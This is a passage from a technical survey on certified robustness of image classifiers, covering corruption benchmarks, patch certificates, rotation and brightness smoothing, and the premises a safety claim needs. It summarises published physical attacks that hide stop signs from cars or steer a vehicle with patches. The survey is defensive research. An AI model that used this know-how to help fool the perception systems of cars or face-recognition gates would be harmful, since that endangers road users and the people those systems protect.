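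*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) notes that ImageNet-C contains no rotations, shifts or objects that block the view, all of which are common. Shifts matter because a moving camera produces them constantly and their L2 norms are large. Moving the single edge from the blur example sideways by one pixel changes the image by an L2 norm of 13.

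The strongest severities may be too harsh for a fair test. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), by contrast, treats common corruptions as preserving the true label, however large their norms. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) points out that people can recognize fog at a glance even at its mildest setting.

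An ImageNet-C average also doesn't measure any particular camera's failure rate, because it gives all 15 corruption types equal weight. The definition of corruption robustness instead weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Fog is one-fifteenth of the average, which is far too much for a warehouse camera and may be too little for a car on a foggy coast. An operator would need to know how often each condition occurs at the site and test the smoothed classifier on photographs taken there.

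## Physical attacks: stickers, patches and printed objects

A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera instead of the image file. The attacker puts a sticker on a road sign or wears printed glasses, and the camera passes the resulting image to the classifier. The attacker needs no access to the computer, so this is an obvious way to attack a car or a face-recognition gate.

### Why the changes are large and visible

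A change with an L2 norm of 3, spread over a whole photograph, moves each value by only about two gray levels, and a printer and a camera would destroy most patterns that faint. Printers reproduce colors only roughly, and cameras add noise, blur and compression. Distance and angle, which the attacker doesn't control, determine which pixel records which part of the pattern. To work under all these conditions, a pattern needs coarse shapes and strong contrasts. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes patches that steer an autonomous test vehicle and were optimized under varied brightness, contrast and scale, with added blur.

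Physical attacks change only part of the image because the attacker can reach the sign but not the sky behind it. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) point out in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that these changes can be visible as long as they don't arouse suspicion. Most people would take a few stickers on a stop sign for vandalism, while a printed poster over the whole sign would look highly suspicious. The measured thresholds at which people notice image changes therefore hardly limit a physical attacker.

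Later research built on three early attacks. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. In 2017, Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a sticker that makes a classifier assign a chosen class to any object carrying it. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier mistake stop signs for other signs, such as speed limit signs, by putting stickers on them.

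### The L2 norm of a sticker

If a patch covers a fraction f of a 224 by 224 pixel color photograph and shifts every color value under it by a, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the L2 norm of the change is 388a√f. For a patch that covers 2% of the image and a shift of 0.5, the norm is about 27. A certified radius of 3 includes a shift of that size in at most 12 pixels.

| Share of the image | Example | L2 norm at a shift of 0.5 | Largest uniform shift at norm 3 |
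|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | square of about 22 by 22 pixels | 19 | 20 gray levels |
| 2% | square of about 32 by 32 pixels | 27 | 14 gray levels |
| 6.5% | eyeglass frames | 49 | 8 gray levels |
| 10% | square of about 71 by 71 pixels | 61 | 6 gray levels |
| 25% | square half as wide as the image | 97 | 4 gray levels |

The shift of 0.5 is an assumption, but even a sticker with less contrast changes the image by far more than the certified radius. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 in L2 norm, so covering 2% of one with a piece of another gives a norm of about 18. To stay within a radius of 3, a sticker of that size would have to match the surface under it to within about 14 gray levels.

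More smoothing noise would not solve this. With 100,000 noisy copies, certifying a radius of 27 requires a σ of at least 7.2, which is more than seven times the range from black to white. Such a radius would also be undesirable, because it is close to the norm of 30 at which the changes designed by Gaziv and colleagues altered most people's answers. A certificate that covers stickers but not pictures people would put in another class needs a region shaped differently from an L2 ball.

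A sticker farther from the camera takes up less of the image. At ten times the distance, the 2% patch covers about ten pixels, and its norm falls to 2.7. But many systems crop the sign and enlarge it to a fixed size before classifying it, which restores the sticker's share of the image and its norm. The norm is also lower when the classifier's input is smaller. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, a patch over 2% of the area has a norm of about 4 at the same contrast, so a given certified radius is a larger fraction of that norm.

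### Smoothing tested against glasses and stickers

Wu and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers against adversarial glasses and stickers, which they added to the images only digitally. They used Cohen and colleagues' noise levels (σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) and 1,000 noisy copies per prediction. They expect real attacks to do somewhat less damage, because a real attacker also has to cope with printing and changing viewpoints.

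The face experiment used a network trained to recognize ten people in 224 by 224 pixel photographs. The eyeglass frames covered 6.5% of each picture. Even relatively weak attacks pushed the accuracy of the smoothed classifiers below 20%, and strong ones often brought it close to zero. The same classifiers did well against the changes that smoothing is meant for. Under attacks with an L2 norm of 3, they recognized 53%, 72% and 83% of the faces, in order of increasing σ, compared with 3% for the undefended network. If the frames shift pixel values by about half the range, the L2 norm of that change is about 16 times as large as in those attacks.

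Smoothing also helped little against adversarial patches on faces. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is for a network that Wu and colleagues trained on faces with adversarial rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels.

| Share of the image under the patch | Undefended | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3 | 99.0 | 97.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
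| 5% | 80.7 | 60.4 | 81.1 | 62.0 | 98.7 |
| 10% | 41.2 | 26.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 97.8 |
| 15% | 19.4 | 13.8 | 33.9 | 33.8 | 97.2 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 6.7 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 81.2 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 5.2 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 24.2 |

With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier did worse than the undefended network at every patch size. With σ = 0.5 it did better, but it still misclassified about two thirds of the faces once the patch covered 15% of the picture.

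Smoothing did best on stop signs. Wu and colleagues attacked 40 of them, in images of 32 by 32 pixels. Against the strongest sticker attack, smoothing with σ = 0.25 kept 62.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for the undefended network and 42.5% for the best network with ordinary adversarial training. Under L2 attacks of norm 3 on all kinds of sign, smoothing with the same σ kept only 15%. The two tests used different signs, so the comparison is loose, but an attack seems harder when it is confined to a few small rectangles than when it can change any pixel.

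Training on rectangles raised accuracy on the attacked stop signs to 90.5%. But this defense has no proof of robustness, so a better attack might still defeat it.

### Certificates for patches of limited area

A patch certificate limits the area of a change instead of its L2 norm. It covers any pixel values within a square of a given size, anywhere in the image. A certificate for squares of 32 by 32 pixels therefore covers both a faint square and a white square on a black background, a change with an L2 norm of 55.

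Ablation can certify a classifier against patches by showing it only a small part of the image at a time. In the method that Levine and Feizi published in 2020, the visible part can be a vertical band, and the classifier votes once for each position of the band. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 positions, because bands that run past one edge continue at the other. If each band is 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands. The patch could switch each of those 50 votes from the leading class to another, narrowing the lead by two each time, so it cannot change the answer if the leading class is more than 100 votes ahead. But a narrow band often shows too little to recognize an object. The method classified only 44.4% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and certified 14.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image.

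Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hid a small part of the image instead and left the rest visible. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, their formula gives 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide, in a grid with steps of 33 pixels. Neighboring masks overlap enough that at least one of the 36 hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The system then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
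2. If they disagree, take each copy whose answer differs from the most common one. Keep its mask and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If the answer stays the same every time, return it.
3. If no answer passes this check, return the most common answer from step 1.

To certify a test image, the researchers run the classifier on the clean image with each pair of masks, 666 combinations counting each mask paired with itself. If the classifier is right every time, no patch of the stated size can make the system return a wrong answer.

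When a mask hides the whole patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly. The 36 copies therefore cannot all receive the same wrong label in step 1. A wrong label also fails the check in step 2, because one of the added masks hides the patch and makes the classifier's label correct. If the correct label is in the minority, the copy whose mask hides the patch passes the check, because the classifier is right about the clean image under any two masks. If the correct label is the most common one, step 3 returns it. The proof uses no noise or sampling, so the certificate has no 0.1% chance of error.

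On ImageNet, the best version certified 62.1% of photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and 20.5% against a square half as wide as the image, which covers a quarter of its area. It classified 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network.

The defender has to choose the size and shape of the patch in advance, and the proof doesn't hold if the actual patch is larger than planned. Blur and compression make this choice harder because they spread a sticker's effect a few pixels beyond its edge. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 photographs against a square covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against every rectangle with that area and 45.8% against two squares of 1% each. Eyeglass frames are an awkward shape because any single rectangle that covers them also hides the eyes.

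Patch and L2 certificates each protect against some image changes that the other doesn't. For example, a smoothed classifier may be able to certify a shift of every pixel value by one gray level, but a patch defense can't hide that shift with a mask because it covers the whole picture.

### Recent results

Later work improved classifier training and reduced the computation required. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) kept the procedure of Xiang and colleagues but trained the network on masked images, which raised the share of images certified against a 2% patch to 64.9%.

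*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 75.5%, with only one round of masking. The paper proves that at least k of its masks completely hide any patch, but not that its voting rule then returns the right class. When the masked copies disagree, the rule picks a class with exactly k votes. A certificate has to allow for an attacker who controls the answer on every copy where part of the patch is visible. Such an attacker could give a wrong class exactly k votes and leave the right class with k + 1, and the rule would return the wrong class.

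One round of masking can prove a weaker guarantee, that a successful attack always causes a disagreement, which can trigger an alarm. In 2021, Xiang and colleagues measured 74.3% for an earlier defense with this guarantee. The 75.5% is probably best compared with that figure, which leaves 64.9% as the best supported result among these methods for recovering the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested such alarms with real patch attacks and found that, on ImageNet, the certified rates came close to the measured success rates. An alarm may be enough when a person can take over, but an attacker can set it off on purpose, which is a serious problem for a driverless car.

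Another weakness is that a deployed system doesn't know whether an incoming picture already has a patch in it. The published percentages come from clean test images with known labels, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch certificates to classifiers that name several objects in one image, likewise uses certification only for evaluation. A deployed system can check whether all the masked copies agree with the answer for the unmasked picture, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this check must fail whenever a patch has fooled the classifier on an otherwise certifiable image. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, which contradicts the answer for the unmasked picture. The system may still return the right class, but it cannot certify it.

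Zhou and colleagues solve this by using up to four masks at once and applying different rules to clean and attacked images. They attacked 500 photographs with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image. Their defence gave a correct and certified answer for 35.1% of the photographs where the patch fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. The extra masks lower the share of clean images certified against a patch of 32 by 32 pixels from 53.4% with PatchCURE to 39.5%. Only 15.6% of clean images have a guarantee that every patched version can also be certified.

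### Certifying traffic signs

Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually large enough to recognize with a corner hidden, but traffic signs may differ only by a few digits in the middle. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied the method of Xiang and colleagues to 2,000 German traffic signs. With ordinary training, their two networks classified at least 97.9% of the signs correctly, but the method certified only 1.7% and 4.8% against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. For the smaller network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. A mask over the center hides the digits that distinguish a 30 from an 80.

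Training the larger network on signs partly covered by pairs of masks raised the share of signs with certified predictions from 4.8% to 60.0%. This training also helped against actual patches, which Saxena and colleagues added digitally. The masking defense classified 85.7% of these patched signs correctly with the new training, compared with 74.6% with ordinary training. The undefended network with ordinary training classified 76.6% correctly, so masking slightly reduced accuracy without the new training.

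The new training forces the network to rely on details away from the center. The experiment does not show whether those details would be as reliable on other roads and with other cameras. It also trained each network only once with each method.

### Attacks on cars people can buy

Laboratory tests can prove that a sticker attack is possible, but not how often it would work on a production car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to stop four cars from detecting traffic signs. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from top-selling US brands. Because carmakers keep their recognition models secret, the researchers designed the stickers using public models and hoped they would also work on the cars. They reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tested them on stop signs and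 25 mph speed-limit signs.

Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly tested research models.

Three runs are too few to rule out any one combination, because an attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail all three about 5% of the time. The evidence for a low overall rate is much stronger, with 84 failures in 90 runs.

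Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for many of the failures. Three of the four cars store a sign once they have recognized it. When the researchers showed these cars a sign for as little as one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, the cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognize it. If the car has 20 independent chances to recognize the sign and the attack blocks each with a probability of 90%, the sign stays hidden only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Making a car detect a sign that isn't there is much easier, because one success is enough. With a success probability of only 10% on each of 20 chances, the car would detect the fake sign 88% of the time.

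The test conditions also made recognition easier. The researchers drove at 5 mph in bright sunshine, and at that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters. At 25 mph it would take about 4.5 seconds and have fewer chances to recognize the sign.

Other physical tests had more alarming results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system under real driving conditions. In *Beyond Crash*, researchers programmed a vehicle to go straight and showed it a sequence of patches on a phone screen. The steering followed the patches in every run, in both test environments.

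These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues because the experiments measured different things. The 2019 study tested one commercial system, several years older, and tried to make the car misread signs rather than miss them. The steering experiment used a research vehicle. Together, the tests show that some systems are vulnerable, including at least one recent production car, and that an attack's success on one system poorly predicts its success on another.

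The car's memory for signs blocks many attacks because its camera captures the same sign many times. None of this protection comes from a certified radius, which applies to a single image and does not account for repeated views.

### What real attackers do

Researchers' success rates in attacking cars don't measure how often anyone tries such attacks outside research. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues examined the gap between research on adversarial examples and the experience of security practitioners. They could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients to create an adversarial example, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

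*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why this is so for software that detects network break-ins. Outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients and usually cannot query it, so simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical. Cameras differ because anyone can put a sticker on a public sign, and an attack designed on a public model sometimes works on a secret one, as it did on one of the four cars.

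L2 certificates are no more useful against crude attacks than against optimized ones. Someone can cover a quarter of a stop sign with paint without computing any gradients, and if the sign fills the picture, the change has an L2 norm of around 97. A patch certificate covers both crude and optimized stickers, provided they fit within the chosen area.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks on AI systems, mostly from ATLAS, a public catalog kept by the research organization MITRE. In one group of cases, academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against production systems. The review notes that it is often unclear who would want to carry out such an attack in real life. The tests on commercial cars fit this description.

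An incident record can prove that an attack happened, but a lack of records is weaker evidence that none did. If a car misses a stop sign with stickers on it, investigators may see only a recognition error and ordinary vandalism. A failed attack probably leaves no record. Past cases also may not predict future ones, because AI agents can now do part of an attacker's work.

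## Certificates for rotation, lighting and perceptual distance

Some harmless image changes are very large in L2 norm, so several groups have tried to state certificates in other units, such as degrees of rotation, percent of brightness or perceptual distance.

### The L2 norm of a slight turn or shift

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a portrait of Einstein and measured the average squared change per pixel, in gray levels. Slight rotations gave 577 and 590, and slight sideways shifts gave 871 and 873, with negligible loss of perceived quality. In a 224 by 224 pixel color photograph, the same average changes have an L2 norm of about 37 for the rotations and 45 for the shifts. Noise, blur and heavy compression visibly damaged the portrait but gave only about 309, equivalent to a norm of 27. In an ImageNet example from *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023), a slightly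 altered photograph is farther from the original than a photograph of something quite different is.

The norm of a one-pixel shift depends on how similar neighboring pixels are. If the values in a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.225 and neighbors have a correlation of 0.95, which is plausible for photographs, the norm is

388 × 0.225 × √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 28.

Even with a correlation of 0.99, it is about 12, or four times a certified radius of 3.

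People rarely notice a one-pixel shift. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 participants pairs of photographs side by side and told them that one might be shifted. Participants called the two images the same in 80.7% of trials with a one-pixel shift and 93.3% of trials with no shift. Classifiers can be more sensitive. In an experiment by Azulay and Weiss, cited by Ghildyal and Liu, a one-pixel shift changed a network's top answer for 30% of 1,000 images.

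### Smoothing over brightness

A change in brightness can affect every value in an image, but a single number describes it. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies randomized smoothing to that number. It makes each random copy by adding the same random amount to every value in the image, instead of a separate amount to each.

The L2 proof also works for brightness because brightness changes add up. Brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3. If an attacker brightens the image by a, the random brightness changes keep the same spread but are centered on a, just as the noisy copies shift in the L2 proof. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), measured in brightness.

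With σ = 0.4, certifying every brightness change up to 0.4 in either direction requires a p of just over 84%, since Φ(1) = 0.84. A change of 0.4 has an L2 norm of 155. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the certified accuracy for this range was 70.0%. The smoothed classifier got 72.2% of unaltered photographs right, only 2.2 percentage points less than the 74.4% for an undefended network. A random change in brightness obscures much less of a picture than independent noise in every value.

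Gaussian blur works in a similar way. Blurring twice adds the variances of the two blurs, so the variance is the natural parameter. A blur can't have a negative variance, and Li and colleagues get larger radii by drawing it from an exponential distribution instead of a Gaussian one. If the random blurs have a mean variance of m, the certified limit is

−m ln(2(1 − p)).

With m = 10, the classifier must give the same answer on about 98.6% of the copies to certify blurs with a variance of up to 36 (a standard deviation of six pixels).

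Each change in contrast multiplies the pixel values by a factor, so the logarithms of successive factors add. Combining contrast and brightness is harder because a change in contrast also rescales any earlier change in brightness. Li and colleagues derive a separate bound for the combination.

### Why rotation is harder

A digital image has values only at grid points. After a rotation, most of the new grid points fall between the old ones, so software has to estimate their values from nearby pixels. Rotating a photograph by 15° twice therefore gives a slightly different image from rotating it once by 30°. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) identify this as the main obstacle to certifying rotations, because the brightness proof requires two changes to combine exactly into one.

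Fischer and colleagues offer three defenses, whose guarantees depend on how each bounds the estimation error. Li and colleagues report that, on ImageNet, the Fischer method could certify robustness only against an attacker who tries a few random angles, not one who picks the worst angle.

Li and colleagues cover the whole range of angles with ordinary L2 balls:

1. Rotate the photograph to many evenly spaced angles between −30° and 30°.
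2. Use Gaussian noise to compute a certified L2 radius around each rotated image, and check that the answer is always the same. Let R be the smallest radius.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the L2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest one from step 1.
4. If M is smaller than R, every rotated image lies inside a certified ball, so no angle in the range can change the answer.

The third step must account for infinitely many angles. Li and colleagues measure the distance at many intermediate angles and add a margin for the gaps between them. The margin comes from a limit on how fast the squared distance can grow as the image turns, which depends on the differences between neighboring pixels and on how far each pixel is from the center. This step doesn't run the classifier, so the intermediate angles take little computation, and the result can be reused for other classifiers.

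The balls must be very close together. Under the same assumptions as for the one-pixel shift, an L2 ball of radius 1 covers a rotation of only about 0.03° in either direction, so a range of 60° takes about a thousand balls. Li and colleagues tested different spacings on CIFAR-10 images, with rotations of up to 10° and a small brightness change. With 556 angles and a fine grid of intermediate angles, the average bound M was about 0.05 and certified accuracy was 70.2%. With 56 angles and a coarser grid, M rose to 0.5 and certified accuracy fell to zero.

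The table shows their ImageNet results, with accuracies in percent. "Undefended" is the accuracy of an ordinary network under the strongest attack tried.

| Change | Range | Certified | Unaltered photographs | Undefended | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 18.4 | 45 |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4 | 72.2 | 0.0 | 326 |
| Gaussian blur | variance up to 36 | 51.6 | 59.2 | 8.2 | 46 |
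| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 | 162 |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 2,358 |
| Change of size | ±30% | 26.4 | 50.8 | 49.8 | 1,201 |
| Rotation and brightness | ±30°, ±20% | 26.8 | 45.8 | 21.2 | 2,476 |

For rotation, the certificate provides a proof but hardly any extra accuracy. Under the strongest attack, the smoothed classifier got 37.8% of the photographs right and the undefended network 37.0%. For changes of size, the smoothed classifier did worse than the undefended network, at 36.4% compared with 49.8%. Both certificates need Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 in every pixel, which lowers accuracy far more than random brightness does.

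Better base classifiers should help, since the rotation certificate consists of ordinary L2 certificates, which have improved considerably since 2020. An L2 ball of radius 1 is far too small to contain a one-degree rotation, but many such balls together can cover a much larger rotation.

Later methods extend smoothing to more kinds of change. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies combinations of changes that compose exactly, by bounding how quickly the smoothed class probabilities can vary with the transformation parameters. *GSmooth* (2022) also handles changes that have no simple composition rule, such as pixelation and non-Gaussian blur, by training a network to approximate them. Its certified accuracy is similar to Li and colleagues' on simple changes and lower on these harder ones.

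### Moving the camera

Rotating a photograph imitates only a camera that turns around its line of sight. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and reveal parts of the background that were hidden. No formula can produce the new view from the original photograph alone, because the photograph doesn't contain those parts.

Camera-motion smoothing draws random camera positions instead of random angles, so it needs a model of the scene that can supply the view from each position. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lists it and a later pixel-wise version among the certificates for visual perception. The paper extends this work from classifiers to robots that choose movements from camera images. For these robots, a guarantee has to limit the range of possible actions rather than preserve a single label.

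Flat surfaces are easier to handle because two photographs of the same flat surface from different positions are related by a homography, a formula that maps each point in one picture to a point in the other. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses this relation to compute upper and lower bounds on every pixel value as the camera moves in three dimensions. The method needs no simulator or random sampling. In a test on a classifier that recognizes runways, it revealed weaknesses to camera motion.

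A runway is a favorable case because it is nearly flat. A parked aircraft or a hangar beside it rises above that flat surface, so the homography doesn't describe how its image moves. The paper calls robustness to camera motion an open problem, which seems fair as of 2026. Existing certificates either need a model of the scene or assume it has a simple shape.

### Certificates in perceptual distance

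A certificate in perceptual distance would remove the need to specify each kind of change separately. LPIPS, the distance between two images' network activations, agrees with human judgments on average across many kinds of change. A certificate covering every image within a small LPIPS distance might cover slight rotations, color shifts and noise together.

In 2022, Voráček and Hein certified nearest-prototype classifiers in LPIPS distance. Such a classifier stores example images, called prototypes, and assigns each new image the class of the closest one, also measured by LPIPS. Suppose an image is 0.4 from the nearest dog prototype and 1.0 from the nearest prototype of any other class. LPIPS is an L2 distance, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. A change of less than 0.3 therefore leaves the dog prototype closer than 0.7 and every prototype of another class farther than 0.7, so the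 prediction stays "dog".

However, *E-LPIPS* (2019) shows that LPIPS distance can be made small for images that look different and large for images that look alike. One experiment moved a photograph toward a very different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original as small as that of a slightly noisy copy. The resulting images look clearly different from the original. An LPIPS ball can therefore contain images that people would put in another class, and a certificate for the whole ball would wrongly require the classifier to give them the original's label.

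In the opposite experiment, the researchers kept the L2 change small and maximized the LPIPS distance. The altered photographs still look very similar to the originals, but their average distance from the originals was 3.12 times the mean distance between different images in the dataset with one version of LPIPS, and 1.74 times with another. A reasonable LPIPS radius would not cover these nearly invisible changes, so an attacker could use them without violating the certificate.

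A milder form of this problem occurs even without an attacker. Ghildyal and Liu used LPIPS to decide which of two distorted images was closer to an original, then shifted both distorted images by one pixel. The decision reversed in 2.8% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the pixel L2 norm and 5.8% for E-LPIPS, which the 2019 paper proposes as an attack-resistant alternative. Ghildyal and Liu reduced the rate to about 0.6% by redesigning the network to respond more smoothly to shifts. This makes the distance more suitable for slight camera movements but doesn't prove that it can resist attacks.

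LipSim, a perceptual distance from 2023, comes with a proof that a tiny pixel change can't produce a huge distance, because its network has a bounded Lipschitz constant. But the proof is stated in the L2 norm, and it doesn't establish that images at a small LipSim distance look alike to people.

### Restricting the changes or the noisy copies

A certificate can also be larger if it excludes some changes. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* adds the gradient of the smoothed class probability to the proof, which gives a certified region that extends farthest along the gradient and least in the opposite direction. An L2 radius must hold in every direction, so the shortest distance determines it, and the general L2 gains are small.

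The gains are larger if the attacker can alter only one color channel. For example, if the gradient is spread equally over red, green and blue, any change to red alone is at least 55° away from the worst direction, so the certified region extends farther for such changes. Computing the larger radius requires no change to the smoothed classifier, only an estimate of its gradient from noisy copies of the image.

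However, real changes to one channel have large L2 norms. A norm of 3 spread evenly over the 50,176 red values shifts each by only 3.4 gray levels, while a shift of 0.1 in the red channel, as reddish light might cause, has a norm of 22. To cover that shift, the method would have to enlarge the usual radii at least sevenfold.

Using still more information could in theory remove the limit. The paper proves that all the derivatives of the smoothed classifier at one image together determine its behavior everywhere. The impossibility results for L∞ certificates therefore don't apply to methods that use higher derivatives. The paper's practical method uses only first derivatives.

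Some systems filter the noisy copies instead of restricting the attacker. They might discard copies that look implausible or on which the base classifier is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. This can make the vote look much clearer, but *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the filtered vote into the ordinary radius formula can produce a false certificate.

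Suppose a system discards 90% of the noisy copies and the leading class gets 90% of the remaining votes. With σ = 0.5, the ordinary formula would give a radius of 0.64. However, the smoothing proof applies to the share of all copies that survived and received the leading label, which is only 9%. The formula doesn't account for the fact that the share of discarded copies can change when the attacker changes the image.

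Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the formula certifies a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. They also find label changes inside the claimed radii of a published filter, AuditVotes.

Counting the votes as shares of all the copies, including the discarded ones, restores a valid certificate. In the example with σ = 0.5, the leading class has 9% and the others have at most 1%, which gives a radius of

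(0.5/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ 0.25.

This ignores sampling error, which would lower the radius further. The ordinary formula remains valid for filters whose accepted copies form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted copies is also accepted. Khilji and colleagues prove larger radii for certain other filters by bounding how widely the accepted copies spread. The proofs concern the filtered classifier's answer under an L2 change, so rotations and brightness changes remain just as large in that norm.

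### What a named change leaves out

Certificates for brightness or rotation cover much larger changes than an L2 ball does, but only in a few directions. The uniformly brighter and darker versions of a photograph form a single line in a space with 150,528 dimensions. A classifier smoothed only over brightness may give the same prediction along most of that line and still misclassify the photograph after a change with an L2 norm of 0.1 in another direction.

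The brightness certificates of Li and colleagues assume that every value rises by the same amount, even above 1. Ordinary image storage breaks this assumption. A camera or image file cuts bright areas off at white, so an overexposed sky loses detail that the formula preserves. Rounding to whole gray levels adds another change with an L2 norm of about 0.44. Rounding alone rarely changes a classifier's answer, but a certificate for brightness alone doesn't rule that out.

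Adding an L2 allowance would close some of these gaps but requires a lot of computation. Li and colleagues certify 26.6% of ImageNet photographs against rotations of up to 30°, brightness changes of up to 20% and an additional L2 change of up to 0.05. That allowance is only about a ninth of the L2 norm of the error from rounding pixel values. Certification takes 58 minutes per photograph, or 20 days for their 500 test images, on one graphics processor.

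Combinations that compose exactly are faster to certify but still reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of photographs against blur, shift, brightness and contrast together, but to do so they reduced the maximum blur variance from 36 to 10, the shift from 100 pixels to 10, and the brightness and contrast changes from 40% to 20%. With the wider ranges, they had certified at least 50% of photographs against either blur or shift alone.

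Li and colleagues also tested the same classifier on changes outside its certificate, using the strongest settings of ImageNet-C and four additional corruptions. Its average accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for an undefended network and 25.7% for a network trained with AugMix, a method that mixes randomly altered versions of each image and provides no certificate. It did better than the undefended network on defocus blur (25.6% compared with 14.0%) but worse on fog (18.0% compared with 24.0%) and snow (13.8% compared with 16.0%). It also did worse on brightness (35.8% compared with 56.8%), even though its training included brightness changes. ImageNet-C's strongest brightness change is larger than the certified one and uses a different formula.

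Fog, snow and wear also lack an agreed parameter. The density setting in a fog program could serve as one, but a certificate for the program wouldn't cover real fog. A faded sign or a scratched lens can look different in many ways, and no standard formula relates the damaged image to the clean one. A network can learn to imitate pixelation because software produces exact examples to compare it with, but nobody has exact examples of a sign after ten winters that could be used to bound the network's error.

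## Whether a certified radius supports a safety claim

A certificate applies to one image and one classifier, while a safety claim applies to a whole system in use. To get from "this photograph has a certified radius of 1" to "the system is safe", an operator has to add five premises:

1. Whatever happens to the image before it reaches the classifier changes it by an L2 norm of less than 1.
2. The classifier's answer for the unaltered image is correct.
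3. The deployed system returns the smoothed classifier's answer, using enough noisy copies.
4. The images in use resemble the test images.
5. A correct answer is enough for the rest of the system to act safely.

The argument fails if any of these is false, and a larger certified radius makes only the first easier to satisfy.

### Where the change has a known L2 bound

Nobody can promise that an outdoor camera's pictures will change by less than 1 in L2 norm. Shifting a picture by one pixel changes it by about 28, and a sticker covering 2% of it changes it by about 27. The promise is more realistic for errors that arise after the camera has taken the picture, because an engineer can calculate or measure them.

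Rounding to 8 bits is the simplest case, since it can't change a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by more than 0.76 in L2 norm. Some compression formats also limit the error. JPEG-LS has a near-lossless mode in which the user sets the largest permitted change to any pixel value. A limit of one gray level keeps the L2 norm of the change at or below 1.52, and two gray levels at or below 3.04. Ordinary JPEG has no such setting, but a service that still has the original can subtract one image from the other and compute the norm exactly.

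The change caused by some sensor defects is also bounded. Suppose a camera takes 2,240 by 2,240 pixel images, and software shrinks them by averaging ten-by-ten blocks. A dead pixel then changes each color value of one averaged pixel by at most 0.01. If no two dead pixels share a block, a radius of 1 covers about 3,300 of them. It doesn't cover 100 dead pixels that fill a single block, because they can turn an averaged pixel from white to black, a change of norm 1.73.

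Classifiers already tolerate most accidental errors of this size, so for them the certificate mainly replaces a test result with a proof. But an attacker who can alter a file slightly can usually alter it a lot, so the change may exceed any certified radius. A digital signature detects any alteration, so a system that can use one has little need for a robustness certificate on the same channel.

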